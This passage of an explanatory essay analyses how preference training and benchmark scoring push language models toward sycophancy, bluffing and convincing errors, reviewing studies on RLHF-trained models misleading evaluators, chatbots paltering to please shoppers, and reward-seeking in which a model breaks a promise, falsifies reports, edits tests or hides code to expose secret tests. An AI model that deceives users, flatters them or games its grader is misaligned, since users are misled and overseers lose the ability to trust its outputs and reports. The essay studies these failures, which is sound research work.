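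probability that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88 per cent. Developers use the formula in reverse. If raters choose A 73 per cent of the time, developers infer a gap of about 1, the natural logarithm of 73/27.

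The reward therefore reflects how often raters choose an answer, but not why. If they choose one answer 73 per cent of the time because it is correct, and another 73 per cent of the time because it flatters the user, both get the same lead in reward over the answers they were compared with.

### From scores to behaviour

If developers trained the language model to earn high rewards without any limit, it could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and look for the model that maximises

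average reward − (1/β) × drift

The drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the old one. For each answer, the new model's probability of giving it is divided by the old model's, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new model's answers. It is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability.

The number β (beta) sets the optimisation pressure. When β is large, the penalty for drift is small and the model can change a lot to increase its reward. Many other papers use β for the penalty itself, so that a larger β means less pressure. Readers comparing papers therefore have to check which convention each one uses.

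This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised account, training only changes how often the model gives each answer it could already have given. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 7.4 when β is 2.

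From here, Shapira and colleagues derive how much training changes the frequency of any trait an answer can have. The change equals the covariance between the trait and the weight e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Covariance measures whether two things tend to go together, here across the answers the starting model would give. Training therefore makes agreement with a mistaken user more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than correcting ones. Under weak pressure, it is enough to compare the average rewards of the two kinds of answer.

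The condition has no term for truth or falsehood. The same rule determines whether accurate, polite or long answers become more or less common.

### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20 per cent of the time and corrects it 80 per cent of the time. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers have the same reward and all corrections have the same reward. Suppose also that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 73 per cent of the time, so the reward for agreeing is about 1 higher than the reward for correcting.

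The odds of agreement start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β at 1, training multiplies them by 2.7, which gives 0.68, and the model now agrees about 40 per cent of the time. With β at 2, training multiplies them by 7.4, and the model, which usually corrected this user before training, now agrees about 65 per cent of the time. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

If raters instead choose the correction 73 per cent of the time, training divides the odds by the same factors.

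| Starting rate of agreement | What raters favour | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agreement, 73% of the time | 40% | 65% |
| 20% | Correction, 73% of the time | 8% | 3% |
| 1% | Agreement, 73% of the time | 2.7% | 7% |

The same process can therefore make a model's answers more or less truthful, depending on whether raters prefer answers that correct users' mistakes or answers that agree with them. Stronger optimization for those preferences increases the benefit or the harm.

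The effect also depends on the starting model. If the model agrees with the error only 1 per cent of the time because it knows the right answer, raters with the same bias raise the rate to just 2.7 per cent at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to the share of agreeing answers multiplied by the share of correcting ones, a product that is tiny when the model nearly always does the same thing. On this account, preference training does the most damage on questions where the model is unsure. But knowing the right answer gives only limited protection, since at β = 5 the rate of agreement in the example would climb from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent.

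Real answers vary in quality, and this can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn much more. If one correction in ten earns 3, the average correction earns only 0.3, so weak optimisation favours agreement. At β = 0.5, the rate of agreement rises from 20 to about 23 per cent. Stronger optimisation favours the rare corrections that earn 3, and at β = 2 the rate falls to about 4 per cent. Developers therefore cannot safely infer the effect of strong optimisation on sycophancy from the effect of weak optimisation.

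### Picking the best of many answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Like β, N controls how strongly the process favours high-scoring answers, and a larger N favours them more.

Similarly, selection makes a trait more common when answers with that trait are over-represented near the top of the ranking. The size of a lead in score matters only through how often it changes the order. In the worked example, where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the user sees a correction only if all N answers are corrections. With four answers this happens 41 per cent of the time, so the rate of agreement rises from 20 to 59 per cent. Actual scores overlap, so the rise would be slower.

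Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects when they optimised against the reward model for Claude 2. In one test, a user asks about a famous poem but names the wrong poet, and the chatbot fails to correct the mistake. This error became less common when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. It became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as did warmer feedback on texts the user claimed to like. The covariance condition may explain the difference, because the result depends on which answers the starting model tends to give as well as on the reward model, and the two experiments started from different models, but nobody has checked this.

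They also ran selection on answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 reward model ranked highest out of 4,096 still agreed with the user about 75 per cent of the time. With an ideal selector that always put truthful answers first, the figure was about 25 per cent. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had written at least one truthful answer, but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one higher. Selection with the reward model reduced sycophancy compared with no selection, but much less than it could have.

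### Which rater bias matters

Optimisation amplifies a gap in rewards between answers that agree with a user's error and answers that correct it. In preference training, that gap comes from the raters, and Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between one answer of each kind can create it. For each such pair, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the raters' choices into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer and the chance that they prefer the correcting one. If these log-odds are positive on average, agreeing answers have the higher average reward. This holds exactly only if the formula fits the raters' choices perfectly, and approximately if the fit is close.

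How often agreement wins does not settle whether training will make it more common, because a heavy defeat counts for more than a narrow victory. Suppose that four-fifths of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 73 per cent of the time, and that the other fifth are so clumsy that they win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters would then choose agreement in 59 per cent of all comparisons. Yet the average log-odds would be slightly negative, at about −0.1, and the very weakest optimisation would make agreement a little rarer. At β = 1, however, agreement would rise from 20 to about 35 per cent, because the reweighting would almost eliminate the clumsy agreeing answers and multiply the persuasive ones. The false answers that survive stronger optimisation are therefore those that convinced the raters, which is the closest parallel in the mathematics to Coeckelbergh's sophist.

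This bias follows the user's belief on either side of a debate, so a developer could not remove it by balancing the political views in the data.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this bias. Raters may favour an answer that seems supportive and spares the user's feelings, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief and reward the answer that agrees with them. If the second reason is common, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic chatbots. The large margin on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture but is not a test of it, because the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions.

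### How often rewards favour agreement

To measure how often reward models score agreement above accuracy, Shapira and colleagues used the questions published by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one with "Are you sure?". For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that were accurate. Three public reward models then scored all 128. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers written to support the user's view scored higher on average.

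These reward models therefore favoured the correction for most questions, so optimisation should make the model more truthful. The researchers tested this by splitting the questions by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, then running best-of-N selection with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

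The share of 30 to 40 per cent is not an estimate for current commercial chatbots, because the three reward models were small, with between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger private ones. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers along with their content. An answer written to support the user is likely to sound warmer and less hesitant, and a reward model might be scoring that tone. Some of the questions don't involve a false belief, such as one in which the user asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and guesses blue. The split by sign is more informative than the share because it tests a prediction about the direction of change, which was correct.

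### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues use the same mathematics to derive a remedy: developers could subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The right amount produces the one model that stays closest to the result of ordinary preference training while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. When agreement has no advantage, the amount is zero. In the worked example it is 1, which cancels the lead that raters gave to agreement and returns the rate of such agreement to 20 per cent. The penalty doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections, so the model can still learn from raters to prefer, say, the clearer of two corrections.

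The right penalty differs from question to question, so the paper also describes a version with a single penalty for all questions, which holds the rate down on average. In either version the penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that already agreed with a fifth of false beliefs would go on doing so.

The remedy also requires a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement a chatbot conveys through emphasis or omission. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Penalising agreement with every belief would also penalise agreement with users who are right, which is much of the agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in preference data. The paper did not test the penalty in training, but it cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted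 a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to judge their models, add to the pressure from raters to sound sure. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this rule "I don't know" is never the best answer, because even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score.

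The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Students follow the same strategy when they guess on a multiple-choice exam instead of leaving a question blank.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an honest admission may still score lower than a passable answer with invented facts. If two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on nearly every leaderboard. A company that wants a high position therefore has a reason to release the guesser. Adding a few tests for invented facts would not change this much, because the other tests would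 still outweigh them.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to text prediction, which is unreliable on rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, they expect the model to get roughly a fifth or more of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know, but scoring answers only as right or wrong discourages this. The researchers also note that preference training has reduced some kinds of falsehood, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

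Checkable rewards encourage a model to give the right answer when it can find it, but if they give no credit for an honest "I don't know", they also encourage it to bluff when it can't. Letting the model search the web helps only when the search succeeds, because the rewards still favour guessing after a failed search.

They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A test could include the instruction to answer only if more than 90 per cent confident, and give one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus nine for a wrong one. A model that was 80 per cent sure would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that was 95 per cent sure would gain half a point. They want this rule in the main benchmarks that companies already compete on. Several national exams in India use or have used similar penalties, as did earlier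 versions of the American SAT.

The argument shows which strategy earns the highest score, but not how much of the bluffing in actual chatbots comes from benchmarks. It also concerns guessing more than tone. A grader that looks only for the right date will give "perhaps the third of March" the same mark as a flat assertion, so these tests push a model to commit to an answer but not necessarily to sound certain. Raters push it to sound certain if, like the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues, they find fewer errors in an answer that sounds authoritative. A model under both pressures would learn to guess confidently when it doesn't know the answer.

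## Experiments in which training for approval made errors more convincing

In theory, preference training can make a false answer more common if raters like it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether people then accept more of a real model's mistakes. The researchers gave models questions with known answers before and after preference training, and asked people whether the outputs were correct.

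Wen and colleagues looked for unintended sophistry, in which a model learns to make wrong answers look right without its developers intending it. Other researchers had already built misleading models by telling them to deceive, training them on bad examples or designing rewards that were easy to exploit.

Their explanation involves three rewards. The oracle reward is whether an answer is correct, which is what developers want but is too expensive to check for every training example. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model. A model may learn to score well with the stand-in without becoming more correct. If the stand-in has the same weaknesses as people, the model's answers will fool people too.

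### The reading and programming tests

For the reading test, the researchers used passages about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long. Each came with a question and two answers, one correct and one that had tempted earlier readers. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One was task-specific, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other was general, trained on votes in Chatbot Arena.

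In the programming test, a model of similar size wrote solutions to difficult problems. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program had to pass them all to count as correct. A pilot study had shown that people checking such programs wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests, as a stand-in for people's verdicts. Passing those two tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

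The 35 readers who served as evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The ten programmers who evaluated code were students experienced in Python, and they had ten minutes per question and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

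| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, readers judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than chance. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

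Less careful checking does not explain the results either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nor was the effect due to a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward.

### How the errors became harder to spot

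Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about paying for open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed, and gave the statistics as a reason. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler.

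The programmers evaluating the code tended to look first for common slips, such as reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these. It also wrote more tangled programs, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on running tests. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.1 per cent of the official tests, and an evaluator found a missing condition just by reading the code. The trained model's program passed only 32.6 per cent of the official tests, but it passed all three tests the evaluator wrote.

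All of this can happen without the model detecting its own errors, because under the covariance condition tidy arguments become more common if they tend to earn high rewards. Wen and colleagues also tried to find the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

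The researchers then repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often than after training for approval. The reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was therefore an important part of the cause. But the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, because the reward depended only on which answer it chose, and readers often marked themselves unsure.

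### The missing story

The reading experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it never gave the reward models the story, so they could score how good an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. The code also cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86 to 89 per cent of the cut stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

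They then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let both it and the reward model read the full story. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story made a large difference. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so that pattern had also depended on the model or the instructions.

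In a response published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate flawed supervision by people who lack the time to check long documents. They added that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. The first point reasonably describes some raters. But as a reader objected in the forum discussion of the critique, the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice, and other researchers cite it as a natural example.

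Given the critique, the reading experiment shows that a model trained by a grader who cannot check its claims can learn to fool people who can, at least when they have three minutes. The evaluators had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment does not show that preference training usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were cut off, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

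Their rerun did not include human evaluators, so it does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if they did, users might be better off because there are fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time and people accept 41 per cent of its wrong answers. They are then misled on about 20 per cent of all questions. If training raises accuracy to 72 per cent but people now accept 65 per cent of the wrong answers, they are misled on about 18 per cent.

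### A measure of indifference

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, a wrong answer could be an honest mistake. Frankfurt's bullshitter is different, because what he says does not depend on what he believes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference. For each of many statements, they recorded how probable the model took the statement to be, p, and whether it claimed that the statement was true. They then calculated

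Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

r = (average p when claiming "true" − average p when claiming "false") / (standard deviation of p) × √(q(1 − q))

and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. If it says what it believes, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If it consistently says the opposite, r is close to −1 and the index is again close to 0, because a liar's claims also depend on his beliefs. An index close to 1 means that the model's beliefs reveal almost nothing about its claims.

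Suppose a chatbot in a shop gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that four televisions have a certain feature.

| Televisions it says have the feature | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| The first and second | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The third and fourth | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| The first, second and third | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The first and fourth | 0 | 1 |

If the chatbot says that all four have the feature, the index cannot be calculated, because there are no "false" claims to compare with. This is awkward because saying yes to everything is a clear case of the behaviour the index is supposed to measure.

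### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues applied the index to chatbots in a simulated shop. The customer sees three products and their prices, and the chatbot also has a list of their features. The customer asks for one particular feature, such as a certain kind of screen. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or listed with no information about it. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be most pleased to hear that it had the feature, which gives the chatbot the strongest incentive to say so.

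The chatbots were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained in an earlier project to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot claimed the product had the feature.

| What the chatbot's list said | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
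| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

Training made the chatbots more likely to say yes in every case, including when yes was correct. But a yes now gave the customer much weaker evidence that a product had the feature. If the three cases are equally common, 73 per cent of Llama 3's positive answers before training were about products listed as having the feature. After training, the share was 39 per cent, not much better than the 33 per cent that a chatbot would reach by always saying yes.

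The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The researchers had estimated the models' beliefs by asking them separately whether each product had the feature and recording the probability they gave to "yes". These probabilities changed much less than the claims did. Liang and colleagues attribute the change more to the models no longer being committed to reporting the truth than to confusion about it. This is evidence that the models' answers did not match information they had, whereas in the reading experiment the model often lacked the information it needed.

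An answer could mislead without containing a false statement. One customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, Llama 3 named the two models that had the filter and correctly recommended the cheaper one, at $302. After training, it recommended one at $268 as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", but did not mention that the list did not specify its filter type. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, misleading someone with literally true statements. In a statistical model of customers' decisions, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled after training. Yet more than 80 per cent of the trained chatbot's answers received the highest satisfaction rating.

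### How far the shop result extends

The reward model in the reading experiment had no access to the story, and the customer in the simulated shop could not see the features, so both had to reward answers for how they sounded. Where raters can look up the facts or already know them, the same training might favour the correct answer. Immediate satisfaction is also a cruder target than commercial developers use, since they often ask their raters to judge accuracy. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current chatbots.

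The estimate of belief may also be unreliable when the product list did not mention a feature, because the belief question allowed only "yes" or "no". The chatbot's lack of information could then show only in the probabilities of those two answers, which may not measure it well. The result for features the list said were absent is more reliable, because the chatbot had been given the correct answer.

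Liang and colleagues also counted paltering, unverified claims, vague wording and empty rhetoric in other settings. Training increased these much less there, by roughly 8 to 10 points in a test of 100 assistant roles and 4 to 10 points on political questions. These counts are less reliable than the shop figures. When ten people judged each of 30 conversations, their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM did most of the judging, and it matched the majority of people in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. Its instructions listed "might" and "could" as signs of vague wording, so it may have counted some honest uncertainty as bullshit. This problem does not affect the table above, which compares each claim with a product list.

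The test of assistant roles also included larger commercial models, and GPT-4o scored 0.987 on the Bullshit Index. This score is weak evidence that GPT-4o is indifferent to truth, because the researchers used only cases in which they had told the model about a drawback, such as a fund's high risks. Its beliefs therefore had little reason to vary, so a correlation with its claims would be hard to detect. Some prompts also told the model to sell something. A chatbot that plays down a used car's engine trouble after being told to act as a salesperson may be following instructions rather than showing a habit it learned from raters.

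Asking models to reason before they answered increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 points and paltering by 11.5. The experiment tested only an instruction given to older chatbots and did not test training with checkable rewards.

### Asking the customer later

A customer who is pleased in the shop may be angry when the vacuum cleaner arrives without the right filter. *RLHS* (2025), the project that trained the shop chatbots, therefore changed how the reward was set. Evaluators rated each conversation only after seeing a simulation of what would happen next. Across three kinds of consultation, and in experiments with people, this left users better off than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction remained high.

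The chatbot still learned from approval, but the person giving it now knew more about the consequences of the chatbot's answers. This supports the idea that approval misleads mainly when raters cannot see those consequences. The remedy suits purchases, where a missing feature soon becomes obvious. It is harder to apply to a false claim about history, which a user may repeat for years without learning that it is wrong. A simulation can also reveal an error only if its designers have given it the necessary information. The researchers acknowledge that simple simulations may also fail to capture long chains of cause and effect.

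### From pleasing people to satisfying a grader

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows why replacing human judgement with checkable rewards may not be enough. The reward was already a computer check, but it ran only two simple tests. When the reward required a program to pass every test, the model wrote correct programs more often and misled people less. A checkable reward helps as far as it covers what developers want, and a partial check can train a model to produce work that looks finished but isn't.

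A model trained on many such checks might also learn, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that it is hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that does what the developers intend as long as the grader rewards the same thing.

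They separated the two by changing what the model believed about the grader. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, and neither is more correct. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos reporting that graders reward comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

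grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

The gap is positive if the grader's preference has more influence on the model, negative if users' preference does, and zero if the two have equal influence.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

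Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the opposite. At a late stage of training, the model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At an early stage, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

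Later training made the model's honesty depend more on the grader, rather than simply making the model less honest. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it broke fewer promises than the early version did. This dependence is reassuring only if the grader is good and the model believes it is being graded. In one transcript, the model's reasoning called its plan "explicit deception" before it made the promise and broke it.

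This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their method repeatedly before it gave reliable results. Results from two other models support it. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately trained these models, which learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In one, the average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2. A released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, has shown related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the model hid code in its submissions to expose a task's secret tests.

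A model can satisfy a grader without persuading anyone. If a test accepts only correct programs, even a model trained only to pass it has to write correct programs. The problem Wen and colleagues described returns when the grader is a hurried person, or a second LLM that judges whether an answer seems right. Højmark and colleagues write that the model can then pursue "what looks correct over what is correct". They measured this tendency in programming, and expect that a chatbot trained on human preferences might show it most in conversation. When asked in an online discussion of the paper whether the method could measure sycophancy, one of the researchers thought it could, but said they had not explored such uses much.

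## Sycophancy in deployed chatbots

Most of the models in these experiments were small or never reached the public. The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

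### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI combines many reward signals when it trains a new version of ChatGPT. Different signals measure whether answers are correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

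Shapira and colleagues conjectured that having the person who asked the question rate the answer, as with a thumbs-up, makes chatbots more sycophantic. The OpenAI episode fits that conjecture and their account of how training amplifies what raters prefer. It doesn't test either, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison that removed one change at a time.

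Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release process didn't test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call."

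The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when users liked the new version. It promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even subtle changes. It also planned to give more weight in training to users' long-term satisfaction, which resembles asking customers about a purchase again after it has arrived.

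The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI intended to make the model sycophantic. It supports the claim about training, since the reward led the model to behave in ways its developers had written guidelines against. If OpenAI is right that its other signals had previously kept sycophancy under control, the episode also shows that training on approval doesn't have to produce it.

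### Measuring sycophancy

A release test for sycophancy needs a definition that a computer can apply to thousands of answers. The common definitions measure quite different things, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) used three of them.

In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and a simulated user then disputes the answer, starting with a plain objection and ending with a citation. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one. SycEval separately records cases where the model switches from an incorrect answer to a correct one, which is also yielding but usually helps the user.

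A second test, by Perez and colleagues, concerns opinions. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs. A model that picked at random would match about half the time.

The third, ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy in replies to people seeking advice. An LLM grader checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it could have challenged. Part of ELEPHANT gives the model two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each person's side. If the model tells both people they did nothing wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is talking, and researchers can detect this without deciding who was right.

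Sycophancy scores that count only agreement can't distinguish a model that adopts the user's opinion from one that would have given the same answer anyway, and a chatbot that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score. To reduce the first problem, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same grader as in their study of preference data and counted only inappropriate agreement. Religious beliefs and personal experiences have their own categories, so the grader doesn't have to classify them as true or false. Its labels matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 examples. The grader counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault, so a chatbot with a low rate of inappropriate agreement may still argue too much.

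The Meta researchers then wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree and sent them to 14 commercial and open models. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. On average, the models failed to challenge 34 per cent of the messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, but only 14 per cent of those in which the user seemed open to it.

### Where the habit comes from

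Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy usually blamed on raters was present before preference training began. They tested three small open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy of the model from each stage of training. The table shows the average scores across the three families, in per cent. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had also been trained with checkable rewards.

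| What the test counts | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Matching the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Social sycophancy | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Social sycophancy rose by about 31 points when the models learned from example answers and barely changed afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The last stage, training with checkable rewards, did not fix sycophancy either. During this stage, opinion matching in OLMo 3 rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent.

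This weakens the case that raters cause sycophancy, but doesn't rule them out as a cause. Some scores were already so high after training on the example answers that later training could hardly raise them. The example answers may also reflect raters' tastes. OpenAI says that humans or existing models write the ones it uses, and a model that had already learned to please raters could pass the habit on. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for sycophancy in all their training data. If they are right, more of the responsibility lies with the companies that choose the examples, and less with the public's taste.

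Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made models more sycophantic by training them on example answers alone, without a rater or reward model. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

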